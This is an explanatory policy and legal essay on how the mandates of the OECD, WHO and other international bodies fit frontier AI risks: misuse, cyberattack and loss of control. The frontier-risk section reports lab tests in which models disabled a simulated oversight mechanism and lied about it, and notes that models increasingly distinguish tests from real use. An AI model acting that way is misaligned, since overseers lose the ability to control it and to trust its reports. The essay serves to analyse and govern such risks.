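# How the mandates of existing international institutions shape their handling of frontier AI risks

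## International organisations and the risks of frontier AI

The OECD, UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and several other international organisations work on artificial intelligence (AI), but states founded them for other purposes. They brought their existing tasks, legal powers and expert staff to AI, and most settled their approach before today's most capable systems existed. Their ability to address the gravest risks from those systems therefore depends a good deal on earlier government decisions, often made decades ago.

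### The organisations and who steers them

An international organisation is a body that states set up under a treaty or similar act, with its own organs and staff. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, also requires it to have its own legal personality, meaning it can sign agreements and bear responsibility separately from its members. The G7 and the AI summits that governments have held since 2023 fall outside the definition because they are meetings with no founding treaty.

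Member states control a typical international organisation. They all meet from time to time in a conference or assembly, and a governing council made up of some or all members takes decisions between meetings. The members approve a programme of work and a budget, usually for a year or two. A secretariat of permanent staff, led by a secretary-general or director-general, does the work. It employs the experts and writes the first drafts, which gives it real influence over wording, but it cannot commit the members to anything. It also cannot easily start on a new subject without funding, either from the members' regular contributions or from a voluntary gift that the donor may tie to a particular project.

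A handful of organisations matter most for AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) brings together 38 mostly rich states to work on economic policy, and its members adopted AI principles in 2019. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, treats AI chiefly as a question of ethics, based on a recommendation its member states adopted in 2021. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) was founded in 1865 to connect states' telegraph lines, and today it coordinates the use of radio frequencies and develops technical standards. The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in 2025, a scientific panel and a dialogue among governments, and limited both to non-military matters. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024.

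Other bodies address AI within a single field. The World Health Organization (WHO) deals with health, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies that states comply with the treaty banning those weapons.

### Frontier AI and its main risks

The main international review of the science on frontier risks, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came from outside all of these organisations. Governments had assigned this work at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. A British government institute and a research institute in Montreal provided the secretariat. The OECD and the UN nominated advisers, and the OECD supplied scenarios of AI progress up to 2030.

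Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, programming or answering chemistry questions, unlike a narrow system built only to rank search results or play chess. Because the systems that count as frontier AI change as the technology advances, the wording of a 2019 text on "AI" may cover today's systems even though its drafters had quite different ones in mind.

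The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the summit, singled out three concerns about frontier AI: misuse, control and cybersecurity. Bengio and colleagues instead group weapons and cyberattacks under malicious use, class loss of control as a malfunction, and add "systemic" risks to jobs and human autonomy. The severe harms discussed here are those on the Declaration's list: serious misuse, large-scale cyberattack and loss of control.

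Serious misuse chiefly means help with biological and chemical weapons. General-purpose systems can explain laboratory procedures and work out why an experiment failed. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models during 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. Studies that compare people with and without AI assistance have given mixed results, and an attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. A realistic experiment might itself breach the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention, so researchers mostly test harmless stand-in tasks,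 which makes it hard to settle how much AI would help an attacker.

Cyberattacks depend on finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions. Defenders can use the same ability to find and patch flaws first. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

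Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. It would require systems that can evade oversight and carry out long plans, a propensity to use those abilities against people's intentions, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity, for instance through access to cloud computing. Parts of this behaviour have appeared in laboratory tests. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to reach it "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. On evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level that would enable loss of control. That judgement may not hold for later models. Experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control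 is. Some consider it implausible, while others think that even human extinction is a plausible outcome.

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared definitions of loss of control from laws, research papers and expert statements and found no common one. Several imply that there is no clear way to regain control once it is lost, though the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily do so. The paper proposes a scale based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control can still be contained, though perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control causes maximal and permanent damage, as in human extinction. International organisations are used to issuing warnings and coordinating emergency responses, which could help in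 a bounded event, but only prevention is of any use against a strict one.

### Why these risks are awkward for older institutions

Four features of frontier AI cause most of the difficulty. The first is that the hazard lies in general capability. Inspectors can list toxic chemicals and look for them, but a model's dangerous abilities are hard to separate from its useful ones. Much the same skill lets a model repair a program or produce malware, and a model that helps with vaccine research may also help with a pathogen. Developers cannot always predict which abilities will emerge from training. One model may also serve hospitals, banks and schools at once, so an organisation that divides AI by application could examine each of those uses carefully without ever examining the underlying capability.

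The danger can also arise before public release. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public, and they can use them for AI research itself. A rule that applies only once a product reaches the market or a customer suffers harm comes too late to prevent an accident inside the company. Testing before release helps, but it might miss a dangerous ability because, as Bengio and colleagues found, models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

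The worst events may be rare, and some have never happened, so an organisation that relies on incident reports and statistics has very little data on them. A low incident count offers little reassurance when a single event could be catastrophic. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may choose useless or even harmful measures if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

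Finally, a few companies in very few countries develop frontier AI. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build from scratch. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The United States produced 64.5% of the "notable" models of 2024 and China 24.2%. These shares are only a rough guide to the frontier, because the count also includes models notable for their citations or number of users. The companies keep to themselves much of what they know about the data they used, the safety problems that came up during development and the results of their internal tests. Even an organisation with almost every state as a member can therefore depend on firms in two or three of them for this information.

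Any one capability stays concentrated among a few developers only for a short time. In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were less than a year behind the leading closed models. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, nobody can recall it. International action that relies on there being few developers therefore has to come early.

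### Mandate, agenda and frame

An organisation's mandate sometimes explains its silence on frontier AI risks, as people often suggest, but two other factors may also contribute, and it is useful to distinguish them.

An organisation's mandate is the set of purposes and tasks its member states have given it in its founding treaty and later decisions. Its agenda is what it works on in practice, which depends on its programme, budget and members' priorities. A frame is a description of a problem that determines what counts as a risk, what evidence matters and who should act.

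Suppose the law gives a town's fire brigade a mandate to prevent and fight fires. This year the town council has paid for inspections of old wooden houses, so inspections fill the brigade's agenda. The officers blame house fires on careless residents, and this frame leads them to print leaflets about candles. Then electric scooters with bad batteries begin to catch fire in hallways. The mandate covers these fires from the first day, but they stay off the agenda until the council finds the money. Even then, the brigade may well print another leaflet, on how to charge a scooter, although the manufacturer is at fault.

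An international organisation may fail to act on frontier AI risks for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Its members may never have given it a mandate broad enough to cover loss of control over AI systems. Or the mandate may be broad enough but the members have spent the money on something else, in which case amending the treaty would not help. Or the staff may describe AI in terms of productivity or discrimination, for example, and may therefore never ask whether anyone can still shut a system down. A large, active AI programme is not evidence that an organisation has a mandate to address frontier risks, or that its staff describe AI in terms that cover them.

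### Four questions of fit

Fit is how well an organisation suits a given risk. Four questions test it.

1. Has the organisation the competence? Competence is what it is legally entitled to do under its mandate.
2. Has it an instrument? An instrument is the form in which it can act, such as a binding decision, a recommendation, a technical standard or a report.
3. Does its frame pick out the risk?
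4. Has it access to the facts? Access is the ability to obtain information about a model from the company that developed it.

Suppose that a company's tests cannot rule out that its next model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The danger might well fall within an international health organisation's mandate, since an epidemic is a health matter whatever its origin. But the organisation might respond by issuing guidance to health ministries, few of which supervise AI companies. If it defined risks in terms of outbreaks, it would focus on the pathogen and could easily overlook the model. It would also learn of the test results only if the company, or a government that had seen them, chose to share them, so it might not know of the danger until the model was public.

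A strong answer to one question does not make up for a weak answer to another. A body that may only publish economic statistics could do little with full access to test results, and a power to bind states is of limited use if no one can tell which model to worry about. Some gaps are also harder to close than others. Members can redirect a budget at their next meeting, and a secretariat can hire people who describe the problem in new terms. Access depends on companies and the governments with authority over them. A lack of legal competence may require members to agree on new powers, unless the law allows them to interpret existing ones broadly.

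## What an international organisation is legally allowed to do

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, set out how broadly an organisation may interpret its powers in three advisory opinions, issued in 1949, 1962 and 1996. Advisory opinions answer legal questions from authorised UN bodies and agencies. They are not binding, but lawyers for governments and organisations treat these three as leading statements of the rules.

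### Given powers and implied powers

Under the principle of speciality, an international organisation has only the powers its members gave it for its purposes. A national parliament, by contrast, needs no treaty to legislate on AI, because international law leaves states free to take up any subject. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice tied the limits of an organisation's powers to the "common interests whose promotion those States entrust to them". The Court's predecessor held in 1927 that the commission in charge of the lower Danube had only the functions in its statute, but could use them "to their full extent" wherever the statute set no restriction.

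Drafters cannot foresee every power an organisation will need, and within a few years the United Nations needed one that its Charter does not mention. Attackers had killed several people who worked for the UN, including Folke Bernadotte, its mediator in Palestine, and the General Assembly asked whether the UN could claim compensation from a state that was responsible. In the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the judges found that it could. The UN had to send people to dangerous places, and they might lose their independence if they had to rely on their own governments for protection. The UN also could not do its work if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together each time it had a claim. The judges concluded that an organisation has what lawyers call implied powers, the unwritten powers that come "by necessary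 implication as being essential to the performance of its duties".

In his dissent, Judge Hackworth argued that the majority had gone too far (International Court of Justice, 1949). He accepted an implied power only where an organisation needs it to use a power that the treaty expressly grants. He saw no such need here, because the victims' own governments could still bring claims.

The two views can lead to different results. Suppose a treaty tells an organisation to protect fish stocks and lets it set catch limits. On Hackworth's view, the organisation may also inspect catches, since the limits would have little effect without inspections. The majority's test is based on the organisation's duties, so it might also allow the organisation to act against river pollution if it could not protect the fish otherwise.

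### Who decides whether a power exists

In the early 1960s several members, including France and the Soviet Union, refused to pay for UN forces in the Middle East and the Congo. One argument was that only the Security Council could decide on and finance action to keep the peace, so the General Assembly could not charge members for it. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice rejected this argument by nine votes to five and treated the costs as ordinary expenses of the organisation.

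The International Court of Justice's reasoning extended well beyond money. The Court presumed that when the UN takes action that appears suited to one of its stated purposes, the action is not *ultra vires* (beyond its powers). National legal systems often have a procedure for checking whether an act of government is valid, but the UN has none. In 1945, governments rejected proposals to make the Court the final interpreter of the Charter. Each UN organ must therefore decide the limits of its own authority, at least initially.

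The presumption helps the UN a great deal because its purposes range from peace to economic, social and humanitarian goals, and most serious problems fall under one of them. It was less clear how much the presumption would help an agency that works in a single field.

### The WHO's question about nuclear weapons

The WHO published reports on the health effects of nuclear war in 1983 and 1987. In May 1993 its members, meeting in the World Health Assembly, reasoned that no health service could do much after even one nuclear explosion, so prevention was the only remedy. They also reasoned that prevention required clarity about whether using nuclear weapons was lawful, on which states had disagreed for 48 years. Over some members' opposition, the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether, given the effects on health and the environment, a state that used nuclear weapons in war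 would breach international law, including the WHO's own Constitution.

Thirty-five states sent written statements, and some argued that the WHO was not entitled to request an opinion. The WHO is a specialised agency, which means it has its own treaty and field but works within the UN system. Such an agency may request an opinion if the General Assembly has authorised it to do so, the question is a legal one, and the question arises within the scope of the agency's activities. The WHO had the authorisation, and the judges readily accepted that the question was legal, whatever the politics behind it. They rejected the request because the question did not arise within the scope of the WHO's activities.

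Article 2 of the WHO Constitution lists the organisation's functions in 22 subparagraphs. The International Court of Justice accepted that these allow the WHO to deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, or of any other hazardous activity, and to take measures to protect people in case someone uses such weapons. But the World Health Assembly had asked whether using the weapons was legal, and the judges did not see how the answer would change what the WHO had to do, since injuries such as burns need the same treatment either way.

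The judges also rejected the argument from prevention. The WHO could take only the preventive actions that its listed functions already covered, and the experts behind its 1987 report had written that it was not for them to outline the political steps that would remove the threat. The judges found no implied power either, because a constitution about health did not necessarily imply authority over the legality of weapons.

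The judges then looked at the UN system as a whole, in which the use of force, the regulation of armaments and disarmament are matters for the United Nations itself. If an agency could take up the legality of a weapon just because the weapon affected its aims, the notion of a specialised agency would lose nearly all its meaning. Supporters of the request pointed out that the Health Assembly had adopted it by the required majority, but the judges answered that such a vote does not give an organisation a power it lacks. They accepted that an organisation's settled practice can help show what its treaty means, but they found no such practice at the WHO, and one contested resolution could not create it.

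On 8 July 1996 the Court declined the health agency's request by eleven votes to three. But on the same day it answered a similar question from the General Assembly, which has authority to discuss peace and disarmament.

### Objections to the 1996 opinion

Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma dissented. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* calls the finding "rather unprecedented". Weeramantry disputed the idea that each agency has a separate field. In a passage quoted in Meena's *Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ*, he denied that governments had set up the UN organisations "in a fretwork pattern of neatly dovetailing components". He argued that the same question may well concern two or more of them.

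Weeramantry's point is a good reply to the argument about the UN system, since health overlaps with work, trade and the environment, and agencies often draft standards jointly. It is a weaker reply to the other main reason for the decision, because even if fields overlap, an agency still has to show that the answer to its question bears on its own work.

The legal scholar Virginia Leary, whose criticism Meena also reports, objected that the judges had read the WHO Constitution as if its meaning could not change. Many of the WHO's activities are not listed in Article 2, and its members have related them to its objective of the highest possible level of health. One example is the code on marketing breast-milk substitutes, which they adopted in 1981 with one vote against. A defender of the Court could reply that this code is a recommendation, which Article 2 expressly allows on international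 health matters.

*The Competence of International Organizations and the Advisory Jurisdiction* (Akande, 1998) argues for a wider test of implied powers, under which an organisation may act if the action aims to fulfil its purposes and would make it more effective. The 1949 test asks whether a power is essential, and the difference could matter a great deal for frontier AI. The power to demand the results of a developer's biological tests would help the WHO prepare for outbreaks, but the WHO has carried out its duties since 1948 without it. The WHO would therefore have a fair claim to the results under Akande's test, but probably not under the 1949 test.

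### A rule of thumb and its exceptions

The 1996 opinion suggests a rule of thumb: an organisation may usually deal with a technology's effects in its own field, but has a weaker legal claim to regulate the technology itself. The judges did not state this rule explicitly. They were distinguishing a weapon's effects from the legality of its use, and a product safety rule differs from a ruling on the conduct of a war, but much of their reasoning still applies. If effects in one field were enough to create power over the cause, the health agency could regulate a general-purpose AI model because of pathogens, the labour agency could regulate the same model because of jobs, and UNESCO could do so because of schools.

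Clear words in an organisation's founding treaty, or the fresh consent of states, can overcome the presumption against regulation at source. The WHO provides an example of each. Its Constitution expressly allows it to set safety standards for medicines, which is regulation at source. In 2003 its members also adopted a tobacco treaty that covers advertising, packaging and the contents of cigarettes. The treaty binds only the states that choose to join it, so the WHO could not be accused of seizing this power.

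The presumption may also be weaker for civilian AI than it was for nuclear weapons. In 1996 the judges could point to the United Nations, which was already responsible for disarmament. No organisation has a comparable claim to regulate civilian AI. The UN's new scientific panel and dialogue assess and discuss the technology but make no rules for it. However, if someone describes the danger as a weapon, the objection applies again, because disarmament is the UN's responsibility.

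### Could the WHO make rules for models that help users design pathogens?

Suppose tests show that a new AI model can guide a user through altering a virus so that it spreads more easily. Some governments want the WHO to require developers to test for this ability and hold back any model that has it. Such a rule would formally bind states, which would then have to impose it on their companies.

AI models with dangerous biological abilities are clearly a health concern. Article 2 of the WHO's constitution makes it the "directing and co-ordinating authority" on international health work. The article also lets the WHO propose conventions and regulations, make recommendations on international health matters and, under a final catch-all clause, take "all necessary action" to reach its objective. A recommendation that governments have models tested for dangerous biological abilities would almost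 certainly be lawful, but governments would not have to follow it.

The 1996 opinion both helps and hinders the case for anything stronger. The judges dismissed the question of legality because it made no difference to health. Safeguards on a model might well make a difference, because they could prevent an outbreak. But the Health Assembly had also argued from prevention in 1993, and the judges replied that the need to prevent a harm gives the WHO no functions beyond those on its list. They also found that the catch-all clause did not bring the request within the WHO's powers. And if supporters justified the rule as a measure against biological weapons, opponents would answer that disarmament is the job of other bodies. A rule about laboratory accidents and the spread of disease would have a stronger legal basis, even if it required the same tests.

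The WHO's power to make binding regulations comes from Article 21, which limits it to five subjects.

| Subject of regulations under Article 21 | Could it cover the model? |
|---|---|
| (a) Sanitary and quarantine requirements, and other procedures designed to prevent the international spread of disease | Arguably, as one of the "other procedures" |
| (b) Names for diseases, causes of death and public health practices | No |
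| (c) Standards for diagnostic procedures | Only where doctors use the model for diagnosis |
| (d) Safety, purity and potency of biological, pharmaceutical and similar products in international commerce | Hardly, though it might cover synthetic DNA that a user orders to carry out the model's advice |
| (e) Advertising and labelling of those products | No |

The best argument for binding rules rests on the words "other procedures" in (a). Supporters of a wide reading would say that testing an AI model before release is a procedure, that its purpose is to prevent disease from spreading, and that a health treaty should be interpreted to protect health. The narrow reading is based on the neighbouring words, "sanitary and quarantine requirements". These requirements deal with diseases that already exist and might cross a border, whereas a rule for AI models would try to stop someone from creating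 a disease.

Past practice favours the narrow reading. The main regulations under this power, the International Health Regulations, cover disease from any source, including a deliberate release, but they mostly oblige governments to detect, report and respond to outbreaks. They do not regulate the tools people might use to make a pathogen. Practice can change, and members still use the power. They amended the Regulations in 2024, and the World Health Organization (2024) gave some governments until 19 March 2026 to declare that they could not fully adjust their national laws in time.

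Binding regulations for AI models would therefore rest on a doubtful legal basis, and if the Court followed its 1996 approach, the WHO would more likely lose a challenge than win it. A treaty would be legally safer. The Health Assembly can adopt one by a two-thirds majority on any matter within the WHO's competence, and the consent of the states that join would remove much of the doubt. But a treaty takes years to negotiate, and a state that hosts developers could stay out. Such a state could also escape regulations, because under Article 22 they bind every member except those that reject them in time. The United States, where several of the leading developers are based, rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations in 2025.

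### Why these limits seldom reach a court

If the Health Assembly adopted regulations on AI models anyway, a court would probably never rule on them. Only states can be parties to disputes before the International Court of Justice, so a developer could not sue the WHO there, and international organisations usually have immunity in national courts. The Court can give an advisory opinion only if an authorised body requests one, and a majority that supported the new rules would be very unlikely to do so. The WHO Constitution lets states refer disputes about its meaning to the Court, but a government that opposes a proposal has easier ways to stop it.

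A member state that opposes a piece of work can object while the text is still a draft. Governing bodies often prefer to adopt texts by consensus, so one determined member has a good chance of getting a passage removed. A member can also refuse to approve money for the work, or offer money only for something else. A secretariat that expects such opposition may never propose the work in writing, and outsiders then see no dispute.

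Even a ruling from the Court may not settle the matter. Hogg (1962), in *Peace-Keeping Costs and Charter Obligations*, counted the financing of UN operations among the organisation's most serious problems. Nine judges ruled against the position of France and the Soviet Union in 1962, but the two countries still did not pay. By 1964 the defaulters owed enough to risk losing their votes in the General Assembly, and members got through most of that year's session without formal votes to avoid a showdown. The United States stopped demanding the loss of votes in 1965.

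Politics is also the main check on the WHO's strongest emergency powers. Its Director-General can declare an international health emergency after consulting an expert committee. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022) examined how people inside and outside the organisation have held Directors-General to account for such decisions, and concluded that this accountability needs to be stronger.

A delegate who says that a subject lies "outside the mandate" may be making a legal judgement, or may be politely saying that their government does not want the subject discussed. One sign of the latter is that the same government accepts an equally loose reading of the treaty for work it likes.

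### Why organisations overreach and hold back

International organisations often do less than the law allows, and occasionally more. Political scientists have two main explanations for this.

Principal–agent theory treats member states as principals who hire a secretariat as their agent. The secretariat knows more about the daily work than the members do, and it has its own interests, such as a larger budget or a stronger reputation. Members control it through appointments, reporting duties and money. Their control weakens when they disagree, because the staff can then seek support from one group against another. The theory explains why a secretariat might push into a fashionable subject or neglect a dull or dangerous one.

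Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, in *Rules for the World* (2004), put more weight on bureaucratic culture. An organisation's staff share training and rules that shape what they recognise as a problem. Barnett and Finnemore use this to explain mission creep, in which an organisation gradually takes on tasks beyond its original ones. When the International Monetary Fund's economic programmes failed, for instance, its economists blamed conditions inside the borrowing country and extended their demands to cover those conditions. The same culture can also produce restraint. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, UN officials followed peacekeeping rules that stressed consent and neutrality, and did not press for intervention.

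In 1987, the WHO's experts declined to discuss political steps against nuclear war. In the nuclear weapons case six years later, a majority of member states took the organisation beyond its powers, against the wishes of other members. An organisation can overreach because its member states disagree, even when its staff are cautious.

Both theories predict that an organisation could run many AI projects without addressing frontier risks. If the principal–agent account is right, a secretariat would choose projects that attract donors and do not anger the governments of countries with large developers. If Barnett and Finnemore are right, we would expect health officials to treat AI as another medical tool and write guidance for hospitals, without asking what an attacker could learn from the underlying model.

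## The OECD's economic aims and the idea of trustworthy AI

The OECD adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in 2019. The text clearly reflects the growth and trade aims of the OECD's founding treaty and the digital economy focus of the committee that proposed the standard.

### What the OECD treaty allows

Twenty governments signed the OECD's treaty in Paris on 14 December 1960. The OECD replaced an organisation through which European states had worked together on their economic recovery. Article 1 of the *Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1962) commits the OECD to promoting policies that achieve the highest sustainable growth and employment and a rising standard of living in member countries, while keeping finances stable. The OECD should also contribute to sound economic expansion in developing countries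 and to the growth of world trade.

Public safety is not among these aims, but Article 2 offers a possible route to it. Members promise in that article to develop their scientific and technological resources and to "avoid developments which might endanger their economies or those of other countries". A cyberattack that shut down banks and power grids would endanger an economy on any reading, as would a deliberately started epidemic. But the phrase comes from a clause about growth and financial stability, so the drafters probably had inflation and currency crises in mind. The phrase also commits the members without giving the organisation any power.

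Even so, under the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion, the OECD could study the economic effects of frontier AI, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that it could also work to prevent the economic disasters frontier AI might cause. A lack of legal competence is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the OECD's AI standard has so little on such disasters.

Under Article 5, the OECD can take decisions, which bind all members unless the treaty or the decision provides otherwise. It can also make recommendations to members and enter into agreements with members, other states and international organisations.

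Under Article 6, each member has one vote, and decisions and recommendations need the mutual agreement of all members, unless they unanimously choose another rule for a special case. A member that abstains does not block a decision or recommendation, but it does not apply to that member. A decision binds a member only once that member has completed its own constitutional procedures.

The OECD could therefore adopt a binding decision on how governments should have frontier models tested, if its treaty covers the subject. But the United States could block the decision by voting against it, or abstain and not be bound by it. China does not belong to the OECD, so a decision would not cover Chinese developers. An agreement under Article 5 could cover them, but only if China signed it.

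The OECD's AI standard, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), was made under Article 5(b), the power to make recommendations, so it is not binding as a decision would be. The OECD describes its recommendations as political commitments and expects the governments that accept them to "do their best to implement them". *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's AI website, defends this choice on the ground that countries differ and need room to adapt the principles to their own laws. A non-binding text is also easier for non-members to accept. By December 2023, 46 states had accepted the Recommendation, including eight non-members, among them Brazil, Egypt and Singapore.

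### How the 2019 text came about

The Committee on Digital Economy Policy, since renamed the Digital Policy Committee, proposed the standard. It had worked on computers and communications since 1982. According to the OECD's *In-Depth Evaluation of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy* (2021), its mandate, which members last revised in 2018, was to stimulate the growth of a "trusted digital economy for sustained prosperity". Trust and prosperity were therefore official goals of the committee before it began writing AI principles.

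The OECD held a forum on AI in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In May 2018 the committee agreed to set up an expert group. Wyckoff (2019), an OECD official, gave the group's mission in *AI at the OECD* as "to scope principles to foster trust in and adoption of AI". The group had more than 50 experts and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned their work into a draft, consulted other parts of the OECD and approved the text at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019.

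Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) reported that 42 countries signed the Recommendation, including the United States but not China. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from it.

A vice-minister from South Korea's science and technology ministry chaired the OECD group that shaped the draft. Many of the other officials came from departments of industry, enterprise or the economy, for example in Australia, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Sweden. Nobody on the participant list came from a defence or health ministry. The participants also included IBM, Microsoft, trade unions, privacy campaigners and UNESCO. Among the invited experts were Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, and Verity Harding of DeepMind, so the group had contact with two companies that later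 built frontier systems.

After the meetings, the OECD published a paper on the group's work. The paper's summary begins with productivity gains, efficiency and lower costs, and then turns to "anxieties and ethical concerns".

The committee's economic mandate may have produced the economic frame, since the experts received a task about trust and adoption before they discussed any principles. Timing could also explain it, because in 2018 no AI system could do much of what worries governments today. A group of health or defence officials might also have written little about biological weapons or loss of control at that time.

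The committee's economic approach to AI was probably not just a product of the weak AI systems of 2018, since it treated digital security in much the same way. Governments already knew that cyberattacks could cause severe harm, yet the OECD describes the task of its working party on digital security as strengthening security "without inhibiting the benefits from digital transformation", with a focus on risks to economic and social activities. A comparison with one other subject cannot prove that the same approach would have been taken to more capable AI systems.

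### Why trust matters in the text

The Recommendation's preamble argues that AI can raise productivity and welfare only if people and firms adopt it, and that trustworthiness is "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI". The preamble ends with the hope of turning trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". Companies would then win customers by offering safer and fairer AI, much as carmakers compete on crash-test ratings.

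The OECD's five principles for trustworthy AI cover inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Another five recommendations are for governments. Four are mainly about helping a country develop and use AI, through research funding, computing and data, a favourable policy environment and training for workers. The fifth is about international cooperation. The recommendations say that governments should help trustworthy systems move from research to deployment, but none specifies when governments should delay or prevent the deployment of a dangerous system.

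The text combines economic policy with liberal democratic values, as one might expect from the OECD's membership. Its preamble refers to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the principles on rights and transparency would make sense even if they did nothing for growth.

The argument about trust works best when the customer who chooses a system also suffers if it fails. A hospital that buys a faulty diagnostic tool will soon stop trusting it, so the supplier has good reason to fix it. But a company may be happy with a model that helps it write software while another user uses the same model to break into a power station's network. The company's trust is justified, so the developer faces little threat of losing customers.

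A defender of the frame could answer that one disaster might turn the public against AI altogether, as accidents have turned some countries against nuclear power, so governments that want growth should want to prevent disasters too. This is a good argument about governments but a weaker one about a single developer, which would gain all the profit from a risky release and bear only part of the damage to the industry's reputation.

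### The risks on the list

Under Principle 1.5(c), "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in building, deploying or running a system, should manage risks at every stage. It lists risks related to harmful bias, "human rights including safety, security, and privacy", and labour and intellectual property rights. The Recommendation does not contain the terms "catastrophic", "weapon" or "loss of control", and it uses "frontier" only in a standard disclaimer about national borders.

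The OECD principles can cover risks they do not name. The list in 1.5(c) begins with "Risks include", so it is open to additions. Under principle 1.4(a), systems must not pose unreasonable safety or security risks under "foreseeable use or misuse". A model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon would plainly pose such a risk.

The named risks may still influence what governments do. OECD (2024), a report to the organisation's Council on how Adherents had carried out the Recommendation, gave examples of national action on the safety principle. They included impact assessments for government algorithms in Canada and Mexico, a national data inventory in Türkiye and laws on self-driving cars in several countries. None was a test for dangerous capabilities in a general-purpose model. The report listed the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to research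 the safety of advanced AI, under international cooperation instead. The report gave only a selection of examples, so Adherents may have been doing more. There were also few such bodies to include in early 2024.

### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI in 2019, changed the definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023, and revised much of the rest of the text on 3 May 2024. Comparing the revised text with the 2019 version shows the changes most relevant to frontier AI.

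| Part of the text | 2019 | Since the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | Works towards "human-defined objectives" | Works towards "explicit or implicit objectives"; outputs include content |
| 1.2(b), safeguards | "Capacity for human determination" | Human agency and oversight, including against intentional and unintentional misuse |
| 1.3, transparency | General understanding of AI systems | The same, "including their capabilities and limitations" |
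| 1.4(a), safety | No unreasonable safety risk | No unreasonable safety or security risks |
| 1.4(b), intervention | No equivalent | Ability to override, repair or decommission a harmful system |
| 1.5(c), risks to manage (1.4(c) in 2019) | Privacy, digital security, safety and bias | Harmful bias, human rights including safety, security and privacy, and labour and intellectual property rights |

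The new definition has attracted attention mainly because it covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The removal of "human-defined" may matter more for loss of control. The old definition might arguably have excluded a system that pursued a goal no person had given it, although the principles would almost certainly still have applied to its developer. The new definition clearly includes such a system. It also recognises that systems differ in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment.

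The words on misuse in 1.2(b) fill a gap in the 2019 text, which mentioned misuse only in the safety principle, as one of the conditions under which systems should work properly. AI actors should now also have safeguards against deliberate misuse, accidental misuse and uses that the designer did not intend. The 2024 report justified the change by pointing out that people can put an adaptable system to new purposes. Its examples of deliberate misuse were cyberattacks and disinformation. The clause is wide enough to cover biological and chemical weapons too, though they were not among the examples.

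Clause 1.4(b) came directly out of the debate on frontier AI. The 2024 report traces it to discussions of the "risk of humans losing control over AI systems" at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Six months later, ministers adopted the clause, which provides that systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". The clause does not use the phrase "loss of control". The summary that the OECD publishes with the Recommendation describes the change as a response to "safety concerns" and says that people should be able to intervene "by human interaction", though these words are not in the clause.

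This is good evidence that an institution can quickly add a new concern to an inherited framework when governments press for it. The post on the OECD's website nevertheless claims that the principles address tangible risks "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which the organisation covers through work on possible futures. The post gives only its authors' views, and its claim is hard to reconcile with the history of 1.4(b), since many people considered loss of control hypothetical in 2024.

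Most of the other changes had little to do with severe harm. Ministers added provisions on misinformation, environmental sustainability, responsible business conduct and the compatibility of national rules. They moved traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle because these duties apply to every principle. They also encouraged investment in open-source tools but did not settle whether this includes open-weight models.

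### What a frontier developer would have to do

On paper, the Recommendation covers AI systems before release, including while a company is still training a model and its own engineers are using early versions. The Recommendation's definition of the AI lifecycle begins with planning and design, and risk management should cover every phase.

A company that took the text seriously would look for dangerous abilities during development, build safeguards against misuse, and keep records of its data and decisions so that it could answer questions later. It would also publish meaningful information about what the model can and cannot do. Under 1.4(b), it would need a reliable way to stop the model, including the copies its engineers use internally.

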